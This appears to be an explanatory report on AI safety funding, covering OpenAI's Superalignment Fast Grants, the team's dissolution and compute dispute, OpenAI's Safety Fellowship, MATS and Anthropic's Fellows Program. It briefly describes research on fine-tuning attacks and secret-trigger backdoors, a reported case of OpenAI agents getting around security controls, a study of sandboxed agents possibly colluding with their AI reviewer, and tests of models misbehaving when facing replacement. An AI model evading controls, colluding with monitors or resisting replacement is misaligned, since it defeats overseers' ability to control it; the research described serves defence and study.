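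| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2, ordinary | Llama-2, constrained | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Obedient identity | 79.5% | 8.1% | 83.6% | 9.1% |
| Secret trigger, when present | 90.9% | 10.9% | 82.3% | 1.9% |
| Chat summaries (harmless) | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Database queries (harmless) | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
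| Math problems (harmless) | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

The effect against deliberate attacks is very large for both models. On the harmless tasks, the benefit is mostly limited to Llama-2, because ordinary fine-tuning did Gemma little damage. The models also learned their new tasks nearly as well as under ordinary fine-tuning. The largest drop was in math, where Llama-2 solved 37.4% of the problems instead of 41.7%.

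The defense works only if whoever runs the fine-tuning chooses to use it. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models through an API can impose the constraint, and the researchers suggested it for services such as OpenAI's. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can fine-tune it without the constraint. The researchers also warned that attackers might adapt to the method. Tests on two models of about 7 billion parameters provide little evidence of how it would perform on the largest ones.

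Protecting the opening tokens leaves the safety training as shallow as before. The same paper therefore also tried adding training data that would make its effect reach further into an answer, and later researchers have pursued that aim. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tests a staged training method called Staged-Competence and measures how strongly the trained model avoids each token of an unsafe answer. For each token, it takes

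suppression = log(probability before safety training) − log(probability after safety training)

Average suppression between the 20th and 100th tokens was 3.3 with the baseline method and 9.0 with the new one. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, safety training made a typical unsafe token about 27 times less likely with the baseline and about 8,100 times less likely with the new method. Models trained with the new method also resisted attacks better when the attacker wrote the first words of the answer. So the problem that Qi and Panda's team described was still worth working on two years later, and it now looks at least partly fixable.

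### Steering a model's reasoning

Oxford's grant may have contributed to *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), a paper from Venhoff's work on models that reason at length before they answer. The link to the grant is an inference from the paper's author and its subject, which fits the research agenda Oxford described.

The paper looks for directions inside a model that correspond to habits of reasoning, such as backtracking from a failed approach, expressing uncertainty or testing an idea on an example. A model represents each step of its work as a long list of numbers. A steering vector is another such list, which researchers add to or subtract from the model's own while it is running. If a vector corresponds to backtracking, adding it should make the model backtrack more, and subtracting it should make the model backtrack less.

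This happened on 50 reasoning tasks that the researchers had not used to find the vectors. The results were consistent across the two models they tested, both smaller open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1-Distill series. Most of the habits had clearly different directions, so the vectors were not all increasing a general tendency to write more.

A supervisor could one day use such a vector to make a model double-check itself or to watch for signs that it is unsure. So far, the experiment shows only that researchers can change how a model's written reasoning looks, not that they can make its conclusions more reliable.

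### How much credit does the grant deserve?

An acknowledgement shows that a researcher had a grant, but not that the work would have gone undone without it. For example, on OpenAI's schedule, the money could have arrived at most a few months before the paper by Qi, Panda and their colleagues appeared in June 2024. Qi had already led a 2023 paper on how fine-tuning undermines safety training, and the team took the three attacks in the 2024 paper from that earlier work.

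The researchers also had plenty of other help. They used computing clusters at Princeton and the Center for AI Safety, and Qi held a Princeton fellowship. Two of their co-authors acknowledged a Princeton innovation grant and a research program at Georgetown University. They also noted that others had seen parts of the same pattern, including a group that had already used it to design jailbreaks, so someone else would probably have reached a similar conclusion fairly soon. OpenAI's money most likely helped by giving two people who were already good at this work more time to do it, but that is far from being responsible for the paper.

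The Fast Grants deserve even less credit for *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), in which RS acknowledged the OpenAI grant. The paper is a large collaboration that lists ten other sources of support, including the US National Science Foundation, Google and the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy. It covers the technical side of governing AI, which OpenAI had not asked applicants to study. Researchers commonly list every current funder on every paper, so counting acknowledgements would give the Fast Grants as much credit for this paper as for one that a grantee had proposed in the application.

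Venhoff's case is stronger, because the grant was meant to pay for him to work on a particular subject for an extended period. But as a promising doctoral student in a well-known group, he might have found another funder. In that case, the grant may have changed which subject he chose, or how freely he could pursue it, more than whether he did research at all.

Acknowledgements can also understate what a grant achieved. They leave out students who learned the field with the grant's support and published later under other funding, and failed projects that spared other researchers from trying the same thing. A grant can also free up a professor's other funds for a new project, which no paper would record.

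OpenAI is best placed to measure the grants' effect because it has the rejected proposals. There were so many applicants for each award that some of those rejected were probably almost as good as the weakest winners, and OpenAI could compare what the two groups did over the next two years. If most of the rejected applicants carried out their projects anyway, the grants mainly moved costs from one funder to another, but if most dropped alignment, the grants made a real difference to the recipients. OpenAI does not appear to have published such a comparison.

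## What happened to OpenAI's outside funding after the Superalignment team was dissolved?

OpenAI planned to choose the Fast Grants winners by mid-March 2024 and pay them about a month later. By then, the team behind the program was already losing members.

The Superalignment team had lost one of its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever, before the grants launched. As a member of OpenAI's board, he voted in November 2023 to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive. OpenAI soon rehired Altman, and Sutskever stepped down from the board. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (Kahn, 2024) cites sources who said that he never came back to work and had no role in directing the team after Thanksgiving. Three weeks after Thanksgiving, OpenAI named him as a contributor to the Fast Grants.

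### The team's last months

William Saunders, another contributor to the grants, left in early 2024. In April, OpenAI fired two more, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. OpenAI had accused both of leaking information, according to a person with knowledge of the matter cited in Woo and Palazzolo's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Aschenbrenner was a safety researcher and an ally of Sutskever. Izmailov worked on reasoning and had spent time on the safety team.

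Aschenbrenner later gave his own account in a podcast interview, which Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* summarized. He said that OpenAI's human resources department formally warned him after he raised security concerns with the board, and that OpenAI later gave those concerns as a reason for firing him. OpenAI also accused him of sharing a document containing sensitive information, which he denied. Neither account connects the firing with the grants, but the firing removed the program's most visible organizer in the month when OpenAI had meant to pay the first winners.

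On Tuesday 14 May, Sutskever announced that he was leaving OpenAI. Jan Leike, the team's other leader, immediately followed with a post saying "I resigned", which Fortune quoted the next day. That Friday, Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's core priorities for quite some time, until they reached a breaking point. He said that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough compute for its research.

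OpenAI then told the remaining members of the roughly 25-person team that it was disbanding the group and moving them elsewhere in the company. Publicly, it described this as a reorganization. Engadget's *The OpenAI team tasked with protecting humanity is no more* reports that OpenAI told Bloomberg it was "integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts". Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) adds that, by OpenAI's account, the change had begun weeks earlier. If so, OpenAI began breaking up the team before Leike resigned, and possibly while it was still sending grant agreements to winners.

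### The dispute over compute

Kahn's sources said the team never received anything close to the promised 20% of compute, and that OpenAI turned down its requests. Between quarterly budgets, researchers could ask for "flex" compute, which was extra capacity for new projects. According to the sources, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team its requests had been rejected, and other executives, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. Neither McGrew nor Murati responded to Kahn. One source said the shortage had stopped the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas.

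Five of Kahn's sources said that the team's access to compute got worse after the failed attempt to remove Altman, because Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to argue for its share. Another said that the team had been short of compute from the beginning, which is compatible with the others' account.

The New Yorker later put the team's share at 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, according to the summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*. OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months, so it could not supply the rest of the promised compute later in the four years. Had the team continued, the figure alone would not prove that OpenAI broke its promise, because most of the compute could have come near the end.

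Most of this evidence comes from anonymous sources, who told Kahn they feared losing their jobs or equity. Their fear was reasonable, because OpenAI had required departing employees to sign agreements that let it take back vested equity if they criticized the company. Altman said that he had not known about this provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was fixing its paperwork. The anonymous accounts are easier to believe because Leike complained about compute under his own name.

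OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment, but Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, replied to Leike's posts. They thanked him and wrote that OpenAI needed "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing, careful consideration at every step". Kahn took this to mean more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on making future ones safe. The passages he quotes do not address the 20%.

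Their answer also affected outside researchers, because OpenAI had designed the Fast Grants around superhuman models that did not exist yet. The compute shortage posed little direct threat to the grants, because winners received money, some of it from Eric Schmidt, that they could spend on any company's processors.

### Where the organizers went

OpenAI named 18 contributors in its announcement of the Fast Grants. At least six had left by the end of August 2024: Saunders, Aschenbrenner, Izmailov, Sutskever, Leike and Collin Burns, whom Fortune listed that month among departed researchers. It is unclear how many of the other twelve stayed.

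Leike joined Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, within weeks of resigning. He and Burns, who had both invited newcomers into alignment on OpenAI's behalf, later did the same for Anthropic as mentors for its fellowship. Sutskever co-founded an AI company, Safe Superintelligence, in June 2024. Aschenbrenner later started an investment fund focused on AI.

With the departures, OpenAI also lost much of its expertise in the topic it had put first in its guidance for applicants. Seven of the twelve people who wrote *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* had left by August, so a grantee stuck on a follow-up experiment would have had fewer people at OpenAI to ask.

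### What became of the grants

OpenAI seems to have honored at least some of its awards after it dissolved the team. Xiangyu Qi and Ashwinee Panda acknowledged their grant in a paper that appeared in June 2024, and the University of Virginia announced that Yu Meng had received $200,000. In November, six months after the dissolution, the University of Oxford announced that its grant would fund Constantin Venhoff's doctoral research. Oxford did not say whether the money had arrived, but it probably would not have announced a grant that OpenAI had withdrawn.

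These cases do not show that OpenAI paid all 50 winners in full. It had planned to pay some grants one year at a time, so a winner could have received the first payment in 2024 and still have depended on OpenAI, after its reorganization, for the second.

The help that OpenAI had offered besides money was more vulnerable. A finance department can pay out a signed grant without knowing anything about alignment, but office hours and a useful Slack group need researchers who know the subject and have time to talk. OpenAI could have asked former members of the team to continue this work in their new roles, but it is unclear whether it did, or whether anyone there kept reading the grantees' quarterly progress emails. Losing this contact would have done little harm to Qi and Panda, who already worked on AI safety, but more to someone who had entered the field because of the grant and whose adviser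 could not help.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI renewed any of the student fellowships, as it had hoped to, or considered a second round of grants. On the original schedule, the first year of the fellowships would have ended around spring 2025. One year covers only a small part of a doctorate, so without renewal, a student who had switched to alignment would have needed another funder or an adviser willing to pay for the new topic.

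In February 2026, OpenAI announced a $7.5 million contribution to The Alignment Project and left the choice of research to the fund, which it did not run. In April, it announced its next fellowship, which it called "a new program" and a pilot, without mentioning the Fast Grants.

### Credits for small projects

OpenAI also supported outside researchers on a much smaller scale through its Researcher Access Program, which gives them API credits. OpenAI reopened applications on 3 February 2025 after changing the program. Researchers can apply for up to $1,000 in credits, and OpenAI is especially interested in people early in their careers who have little money or institutional support. The suggested topics include alignment, interpretability, robustness, misuse and the effects of AI on society.

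The $1,000 maximum is one seventy-fifth of what a Superalignment Fellow received for compute and research costs, but it can still pay for a useful experiment. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, it buys 100 million tokens, enough for 50,000 test conversations of 2,000 tokens each. A graduate student could use those to check whether a model gives different answers when someone rephrases the same question. The credits don't cover the student's living expenses or come with a mentor.

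OpenAI reviews applications every three months and may take another four weeks to deliver the credits. Someone who just misses a review could wait about four months. The credits expire after a year, and OpenAI does not extend or renew them.

The researchers also work only with OpenAI's publicly available models, which limits what they can do on some of the suggested topics. For interpretability, OpenAI asks how models work "mechanistically", which is hard to study without the models' weights. Misuse is easier to study from outside, though a researcher searching for ways to abuse a model may look like someone who wants to abuse it. OpenAI holds researchers to its ordinary usage policies and lets them appeal if it has suspended their access by mistake.

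Credits often cover only part of a project. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), a paper from the AI safety group Geodesic Research, acknowledges API credits from both OpenAI and Anthropic but doesn't name the programs. The researchers used the credits to generate training data and grade results with language models. They did their main computing on a British cluster, which they used through the UK's AI Security Institute, and wrote that only this support had made the work possible.

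### The OpenAI Safety Fellowship

OpenAI announced its Safety Fellowship on 6 April 2026. It runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027 and is open to researchers, engineers and practitioners from outside the company. OpenAI invited people from computer science, social science, cybersecurity, privacy, human-computer interaction and related fields.

The priority topics differ from those of the Fast Grants. They include safety evaluation, ethics, robustness, protections that work at large scale, safety methods that preserve privacy, agentic oversight (supervising AI systems that carry out tasks on their own), and the most harmful kinds of misuse. OpenAI did not list weak-to-strong generalization or interpretability, although it said other topics were possible. Researchers can study most of the listed topics in today's models, which fits the emphasis Altman and Brockman had described two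 years earlier.

OpenAI's announcement did not give the size of the stipend. Exame's *OpenAI lança programa de bolsas para engenheiros e pesquisadores* (2026) reported $3,850 a week, the same as Anthropic's fellowship, plus up to $15,000 a month for compute. Over 21 weeks, that comes to a stipend of $80,850 and up to a little over $70,000 for compute. A Safety Fellow can receive about as much in less than five months as a Superalignment Fellow received in a year.

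| | Superalignment Fellowship | OpenAI Safety Fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | December 2023 | April 2026 |
| Length | One year | 21 weeks |
| Stipend | $75,000 | About $81,000 |
| Compute | $75,000, including other research costs | Up to about $70,000, plus API credits |
| Who could apply | Graduate students | Outside researchers, engineers and practitioners |
| Supervision | The student's own adviser | Mentors from OpenAI |
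| Decision | Within four weeks of the deadline | Within 12 weeks of the deadline |
| Expected output | Progress emails and a final write-up | A paper, benchmark, dataset or similar |

The higher weekly pay makes the new fellowship more realistic for an engineer with a well-paid job. But the fellowship is full time, so a professor or an employed engineer would normally need leave, and a doctoral student would have to interrupt other work. The Superalignment Fellowship let students stay where they were and keep the same adviser. It also lasted a year, while a Safety Fellow whose first idea fails has only a few months to find another and still produce a paper or dataset.

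### How OpenAI chose the fellows

Applications closed on 3 May, four weeks after the announcement, and OpenAI promised to notify successful applicants by 25 July. Scholars World, a scholarship-listing site that appears to have reposted the application form, describes three stages: application materials and references, then technical tests and interviews for those who advanced, and finally a live interview with one or more potential mentors. Exame also reported technical tests and interviews with mentors.

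This process is slower than the one for the Fast Grants, but probably fairer to people without impressive credentials. A technical test lets unknown applicants show their ability directly, which the short Fast Grants form hardly did. OpenAI said it would prioritize research ability, technical judgment and execution over specific credentials. According to Scholars World, applicants did not need a doctorate, published papers or machine learning experience. But the same page lists prior research experience as one sign of a good fit, so a physicist changing fields probably had a better chance than someone who had never done research.

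OpenAI runs the fellowship with help from Constellation Institute, an AI safety nonprofit with a research center in Berkeley. Applicants sent their questions to Constellation, and fellows can work at its center or remotely. Constellation also supports Anthropic's fellowship and the Astra Fellowship. Fellows in competing companies' programs can therefore work in the same building and compare results, which may be one of the better reasons to spend the five months in Berkeley. Constellation's influence over who gets in is less clear. OpenAI wrote that it would review all submissions itself, and its staff were to conduct the final interviews.

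Fellows have no internal access, so they work mainly with open-source models and public APIs, according to Scholars World's version of the terms. A fellow studying agentic oversight can build a coding agent from a public model, have a second model supervise it, and measure how often the supervisor catches bad behavior. But the fellow cannot examine the records of agents that OpenAI runs internally, which may contain the most informative failures.

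OpenAI does not appear to have published the number of fellows or their names. At the reported rates, a group of 20 would cost about $3 million in stipends and compute, excluding API credits and the mentors' time. The fellowship is a few weeks old, so it is too early to judge its research.

In September 2026, the Associated Press and the Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI had paused training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models because its agents had got around security controls. The pause came less than two weeks after the fellowship began. It is unclear whether it affected the fellows. They could have continued their work with open-source models, but their mentors may have had more urgent work.

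### OpenAI's mentors in MATS

OpenAI staff also supervise newcomers through MATS, a nonprofit that trains researchers in AI alignment and security. MATS now runs three fellowships a year. Its autumn 2026 fellowship, mainly in Berkeley and London, lasts ten weeks, about half as long as OpenAI's own.

MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team* describes a group of projects with 18 mentors from OpenAI, although the list is tentative and the round is not specified. Most fellows work with one or two mentors on a project that fits the mentors' existing research. As in the developers' own fellowships, they get closer supervision but less freedom than a Fast Grant offered.

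One suggested project concerns coding agents that work in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can do. When an agent asks for permission to do something outside the sandbox, a second AI system approves or denies the request. A fellow might study whether the two systems collude, what the agent does after a denial, or whether a human makes better decisions than the automated reviewer. Other fellows might search for prompts that defeat many models' safeguards, or test whether people can get around a ban by opening new accounts. People who write well but do not run experiments can do conceptual work on subjects such as the concentration of power.

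Several of these projects are close to OpenAI's products. MATS mentions tools that would bring safety research into production, and it accepts "production-quality tooling" as a fellow's main output alongside papers, benchmarks and datasets. This kind of work can improve safety quickly if OpenAI adopts it, but it is less likely to produce an approach that OpenAI's own researchers would never have thought of.

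The two programs share many mentors. Scholars World lists 16 potential mentors for the Safety Fellowship, and nine of them also appear on the MATS page. OpenAI named none of the 16 as contributors when it launched the Fast Grants. But one of the nine, Xiangyu Qi, shared a Fast Grant while he was at Princeton and now works at OpenAI on making language models robust.

### The New Yorker investigation

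OpenAI announced the Safety Fellowship on social media on 6 April, a few hours after The New Yorker published an investigation of the company by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Farrow pointed out the timing on social media, according to The Next Web. He and Marantz had reported the end of the Superalignment and AGI-readiness teams, and that OpenAI had dropped safety from the list of its most significant activities in its US tax filings. When they asked to speak with researchers who worked on existential safety, meaning the prevention of catastrophes that could end humanity, a company representative asked what they meant by the term and told them it was "not, like, a thing".

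OpenAI had not publicly answered the investigation's specific claims when The Next Web published its article. Besides criticizing the timing, The Next Web argues that the fellowship has outsiders work on safety at a distance from OpenAI instead of restoring what the company had dismantled internally. It also notes that OpenAI disbanded two other teams: AGI-readiness in October 2024, when its leader Miles Brundage left, and Mission Alignment in February 2026, after 16 months.

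A fellow with a 21-week appointment and no internal access cannot replace an in-house team, because they cannot examine an unreleased model or argue for a delay when executives meet to decide whether to launch it. But the mentor lists make it hard to claim that OpenAI had stopped doing safety research. The lists for the Safety Fellowship and MATS include 25 different people in total, about as many as the Superalignment team had when OpenAI dissolved it. Some of them work on security or manage programs, and the lists do not show how much compute they get. When Leike left, he complained that his team had too little compute.

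## How does the Anthropic Fellows Program select, pay and supervise its fellows?

Anthropic announced the Anthropic Fellows Program in December 2024 as a pilot for outside researchers. The 14 possible mentors included Jan Leike, who had left OpenAI seven months earlier and joined Anthropic. Anthropic planned to support 10 to 15 fellows for six months of full-time research on AI safety, starting in March 2025, and to pay each a stipend of $2,100 a week. The fellows would also share a research budget of about $10,000 per person per month for compute, data from human participants and other costs, so a project that needed a lot of compute could presumably use what cheaper projects left unspent.

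The stipend was equivalent to about $109,000 a year, far more than most doctoral students earn. But many of the mid-career engineers whom Anthropic mainly wanted would have had to take a pay cut, with no promise of a job afterwards. Anthropic expected 40 hours of research a week and aimed for every fellow to finish as first or joint first author of a paper.

### Shorter fellowships and many more fellows

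Anthropic kept the $2,100 stipend for the cohort of October 2025. It said that a "third-party talent partner" would employ these fellows, which gave them access to health insurance and a retirement plan without making them Anthropic staff. For the cohorts of May and July 2026, Anthropic shortened the fellowship to four months (with a possible extension), raised the stipend to $3,850 a week and offered about $15,000 a month for compute.

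Anthropic has counted more than 200 fellows since early 2025, and at least 185 of them came after the pilot if it kept to its planned size. Anthropic now starts several cohorts a year. It says applications closed on 26 April for a cohort that began on 20 July 2026, and on 26 July for one due to start on 2 November. The deadline for the January 2027 cohort is 18 October. The wait of roughly three months between deadline and start suits an employee who has to give notice, but it is hard on someone out of work.

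The program also reaches younger people than the pilot was meant for. In its 2026 job notices, Anthropic no longer describes mid-career professionals as the program's focus. USC Viterbi (2026), the engineering school of the University of Southern California, recommended the program to recent graduates and to students finishing in December, though this is weak evidence of Anthropic's preferences because a university careers page is written for students.

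The current stipend depends on the subject. Fellows in machine learning systems and reinforcement learning who start in January 2027 will still get $3,850 a week, according to a copy of the job notice in WFH.team's *Anthropic Fellows Program, ML Systems & Reinforcement Learning*. Anthropic now offers economics and policy fellows $4,615 a week, or about $240,000 a year. The latest known figure for AI safety fellows is $3,850 a week, from the notices for the 2026 cohorts, so those who start in January may receive more.

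Anthropic has paid less to fellows outside the United States. On the older terms, a fellow gets $3,850 in the United States, £2,310 in Britain and 4,300 Canadian dollars in Canada. The new economics stipend is £3,440 in Britain and 6,470 Canadian dollars in Canada. If Anthropic used market exchange rates to set the new amounts, British and Canadian fellows on the older terms receive about 20% less than those in the United States.

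### What Anthropic looks for

Anthropic's two main published criteria for the pilot were technical excellence and research potential. Applicants could show technical excellence through experience in machine learning or software engineering, outstanding performance in a technical field, or major open-source work. Evidence of research potential included earlier research, strong and fast programming, and clear communication. Anthropic was "just as interested" in people new to AI safety, provided they had exceptional technical ability.

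The examples of technical excellence included a degree from a top program and competition awards. Anthropic now says it cares much more about whether applicants can carry out research than about their credentials, and that they don't need a doctorate, machine learning experience or published papers. Its firm requirements for the 2026 cohorts were the right to work, fluency in Python and four months of full-time availability.

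For the pilot, Anthropic wanted fellows who were excited about doing safety research full time, including after the fellowship. By the 2026 cohorts, it also listed interest in a full-time role at Anthropic as a sign of a good fit. Strong candidates who plan to return to a university might therefore be unsure whether to mention it.

### The tests and interviews

Selection for the 2026 cohorts began with an application and a reference check, then moved to technical assessments and interviews, and finally a research discussion. Applicants submitted a résumé, work samples and references, and explained their interest in a particular research area, according to Rumage.

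Most of the detail about the later steps comes from four anonymous, unverified posts in Glassdoor's *AI Safety Fellow Interview* (2025), all by candidates who got no offer. The posts agree fairly well about the first test, a timed programming exercise in four parts. A candidate in January 2025 had 90 minutes to design a file system on CodeSignal, a website for such tests. Under the instructions, speed and correct, complete code mattered, but tidiness did not.

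A candidate in September 2025 waited a month for the test, and found it challenging without a background in computer science. An email to this candidate described three further rounds for those who advanced:

1. A 55-minute coding exercise in plain Python, without machine learning.
2. A 55-minute exercise on writing prompts and building software with language models.
3. A 15-minute discussion of research ideas with an Anthropic researcher.

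Interview content seems to have varied. In *AI Safety Fellow Interview Experience*, posted on the interview-preparation site Exponent, a candidate describes a final round that involved debugging part of the code that runs a language model, which the candidate had to do without using a language model.

If the first test still took 90 minutes in September 2025, research ideas took up 15 of the 215 minutes, or about 7%. This makes sense for a program in which mentors supply most of the ideas. Those 15 minutes are a weak test of whether an applicant can find a new research direction, although work samples and references may help show it.

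References can be an obstacle for someone changing careers. The September candidate had to send professors a form for written recommendations, which is easier for a current student than for an engineer who left university ten years ago. Another candidate reported in March 2026 that Anthropic had contacted their referees before setting the programming test. The candidate solved three of the four parts and was rejected, so the referees' effort was wasted. Anthropic seems to have noticed the problem, since for the January cohort in machine learning systems and reinforcement learning it says only that it may ask for references later in the process.

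Anthropic does not appear to have published how many people apply, so applicants cannot estimate their chances, although this was possible for the Fast Grants afterwards.

### Choosing a project and a mentor

Anthropic accepts fellows before they choose from mentors' project ideas. It told applicants for the October 2025 cohort to expect to spend several hours on matching that month, even if they planned to start full-time work later. It is unclear what happens when several fellows want the same mentor, or whether a fellow can propose a question that no mentor has pitched.

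In the pilot, fellows were to have weekly research meetings with Anthropic researchers and talk to them on Slack in between. Anthropic wanted people who could carry out projects independently while accepting feedback on the projects' direction. Fellows would decide how to build their experiments and fix them when they broke, and a mentor could tell them within a week if a result was not worth pursuing.

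It is harder to tell how much attention fellows get now. The pilot had 14 possible mentors for 10 to 15 fellows, or about one each. The safety job notice for May and July 2026 listed 15 mentors, nine of them from the original list, and indicated that there were others. Anthropic still promises close mentorship but no longer mentions weekly meetings in its job notices. Few fellows seem to have described their supervision publicly, so there is little evidence of whether mentors' time has kept up with the number of fellows.

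### Constellation, offices and visas

For the 2026 cohorts, Constellation Institute, the Berkeley center that also helps run OpenAI's fellowship, managed applications and interviews and ran the Berkeley workspace. Anthropic also provided a shared workspace in London. Fellows generally worked remotely or in these spaces, where mentors visited them, rather than in Anthropic's own offices.

This arrangement began to change when Anthropic added projects that were not about safety. By mid-2026, Constellation supported the fellows working on safety and security, while Anthropic supported those on "capabilities-focused" projects, which make models better at tasks. Everyone still applied through Constellation, but Anthropic planned to separate the applications.

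It seems to have done so. For January 2027, people interested in machine learning systems or reinforcement learning apply through the job notice, which does not mention Constellation. Their shared workspace is in San Francisco. Constellation may still manage applications from safety researchers.

Anthropic does not sponsor visas for fellows, although it does for many employees. Applicants to the pilot needed permission to work in the United States or Britain, with some exceptions for people elsewhere. Anthropic has since added Canada, but fellows must have full-time work authorization in one of the three countries and stay there during the program. They can work remotely within those countries, but a researcher in Bangalore or Berlin would have to get work authorization without Anthropic's sponsorship and move. The rule excludes even strong applicants, which is a serious limit for a program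 meant to widen the pool of researchers.

### Which models can fellows use?

Anthropic wrote that fellows in the pilot would use publicly available APIs and open-source models for all their projects. For later cohorts, it has written that fellows will "primarily" use such external tools. This wording allows exceptions, but Anthropic does not say what they are or which fellows get them.

Through a public API, a fellow can send prompts to a model and record its answers, as any paying customer can. This is enough for many experiments on model behavior. For example, a fellow can place a model in an invented company, give it an email account and see whether it misbehaves when someone plans to replace it. The fellow can then repeat the test on competitors' models, as one group did with 16 models from different companies.

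Fellows can do more with open-source models because they have access to the weights. They can retrain a model, deliberately give it a fault, or watch and change its internal activity as it generates text.

At an illustrative price of $2.50 an hour for a high-end AI processor, the $15,000 in compute funding buys 6,000 hours, enough to run about eight processors continuously for a month. With that, a fellow could retrain a small model many times but could not train anything close to a leading model from scratch.

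A fellow with only these tools cannot examine Claude's internal workings, test a version that Anthropic has not released, compare versions saved at different stages of training, or read the records of internal AI agents. A fellow who finds a worrying pattern in a small open model can use the API to look for it in Claude's answers, but cannot find out whether the same thing is happening inside the model. A mentor with internal access could check this, though Anthropic does not promise fellows this help.

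Using open models also lets other researchers download the same model and check the result, which they could not do if the experiment depended on an unreleased version of Claude.

### Are all the new tracks alignment work?

Anthropic first widened the program by advertising a separate security fellowship for the May and July 2026 cohorts, with the same stipend as the safety fellowship. Later that spring, it expanded the program to five tracks. Anthropic had previously said the program was meant to accelerate AI safety research and foster research talent, but after the expansion it said the purpose was to "foster AI research and engineering talent".

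Much of this new work falls outside alignment.

| Track | Examples of work | Is it alignment? |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Scalable oversight, interpretability, model organisms (models deliberately given a fault for study) | Mostly |
| AI security | Finding software vulnerabilities, studying AI-assisted cyberattacks | Partly |
| Reinforcement learning | Building training tasks for capabilities or safety, studying generalization | Depends on the project |
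| Machine learning systems | Simulating AI chips, building infrastructure for other fellows | Only indirectly |
| Economics and policy | Studying effects on jobs, AI governance | No |

Even the safety track includes some work outside alignment, such as AI welfare. Researchers in that area study whether AI systems could have interests that people should protect, rather than whether the systems do as their operators intend.

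Security research is mostly about people who attack computer systems or misuse AI. Business Today reported in May 2026 that the security track covered offensive security, finding vulnerabilities, and red teaming, in which researchers attack a system to find its weaknesses. A model that helps a criminal write malicious software may be doing what its user asked. But defending a model against jailbreaks is closer to alignment, because a jailbreak makes the model do something its developer tried to prevent.

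Reinforcement learning is the hardest track to classify as safety or capabilities work. Its fellows may build environments, which are scored tasks that a model practices during training. Anthropic suggests environments for safety-related tasks and ones that improve Claude's capabilities in the fellow's area of expertise. A chemist who builds an environment to make Claude better at chemistry is helping Anthropic build a more capable product. Anthropic also suggests studying generalization, which could serve either purpose. OpenAI's Superalignment team treated a question about generalization as central to alignment.

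A fellow could work on Claude in this way without internal access, by writing the environment with public tools and handing it to Anthropic's staff to use in training.

Suggested projects in machine learning systems include using ordinary processors to simulate the work of AI chips, and making an open-source project run on more kinds of chips. Neither has much direct connection to alignment, but fellows on this track may also build infrastructure for other fellows, which could save an alignment researcher weeks of work.

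Economics and policy fellows may study labor markets, AI governance or early warning signs of future risks. Their findings could help governments respond to AI but would not change how models behave.

The expansion creates a problem for people who apply because they care about safety. By mid-2026, Anthropic asked candidates which of the five tracks they preferred but considered them for all five by default, so it could offer a capabilities project to someone who applied to work on alignment. Separate applications make this less likely.

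Anthropic does not say how many of its 200 or more fellows belong to each track. Most of those who started before July 2026 probably worked on safety or security, because the other tracks did not yet exist. As the newer tracks grow, the total will become a poorer measure of how many fellows work on alignment. It is also unclear whether the total includes Anthropic's STEM Fellows, whom Business Today's *Anthropic opens applications for 2027 STEM & conceptual reasoning fellowships* describes as working on Claude's scientific reasoning.

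### More money each month, for less time

The Fast Grants' Superalignment Fellowship paid by the year and Anthropic pays by the week, so it helps to convert both to months:

monthly stipend = weekly stipend × 52 / 12

A stipend of $2,100 a week comes to $9,100 a month, and $3,850 a week comes to about $16,700. The table uses the 2026 safety terms and assumes that a fellow spends all the research money.

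| | Superalignment Fellowship | Anthropic pilot | Anthropic, 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stipend per month | $6,250 | $9,100 | About $16,700 |
| Research money per month | $6,250 | About $10,000 | About $15,000 |
| Total per month | $12,500 | About $19,100 | About $31,700 |
| Length | 12 months | 6 months | 4 months, with possible extension |
| Total over the program | $150,000 | About $115,000 | About $127,000 |
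| Choice of question | Student proposes it | Mentors offer ideas and lead projects | Mentors pitch ideas; fellow chooses and shapes one |
| Supervisor | Student's own adviser | Anthropic researcher | Anthropic researcher |

A 2026 Anthropic fellow receives about two and a half times as much per month as a Superalignment Fellow did, but about $23,000 less in total. OpenAI could have supported a graduate student for about ten months with the money Anthropic spends on one fellow in four months, excluding the mentor's time.

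Each Anthropic fellow can use about $60,000 for research, the same total as in the pilot, but the program now lasts four months instead of six, so the monthly amount has risen by about $5,000. This suits a project that needs a burst of compute, though it leaves the fellow two fewer months to think about the results. The total stipend has grown from $54,600 to about $66,700.

The students also had more say over their spending, because OpenAI hoped to pay the compute money directly to them. Anthropic's pilot fellows shared a budget, and it is unclear who now approves large expenses. A mentor who pitched the project will usually have a view on which experiments to fund.

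## What have Anthropic's fellows found?

By Anthropic's latest count, over 65% of its more than 200 fellows have published work from their fellowship. More than 80% of the first cohort, which was planned for 10 to 15 people, produced research papers, according to Rumage. Anthropic gave the same figure for its "previous cohorts" when it advertised the fellowships for May and July 2026.

The drop may only mean that many of the fellows are new. If 80% of fellows publish once they have had time to finish, and nobody publishes sooner, then the 130 who have published come from a group of about 163, and the other 37 or so are recent arrivals. Anthropic planned cohorts for both May and July 2026, which could easily include 37 people.

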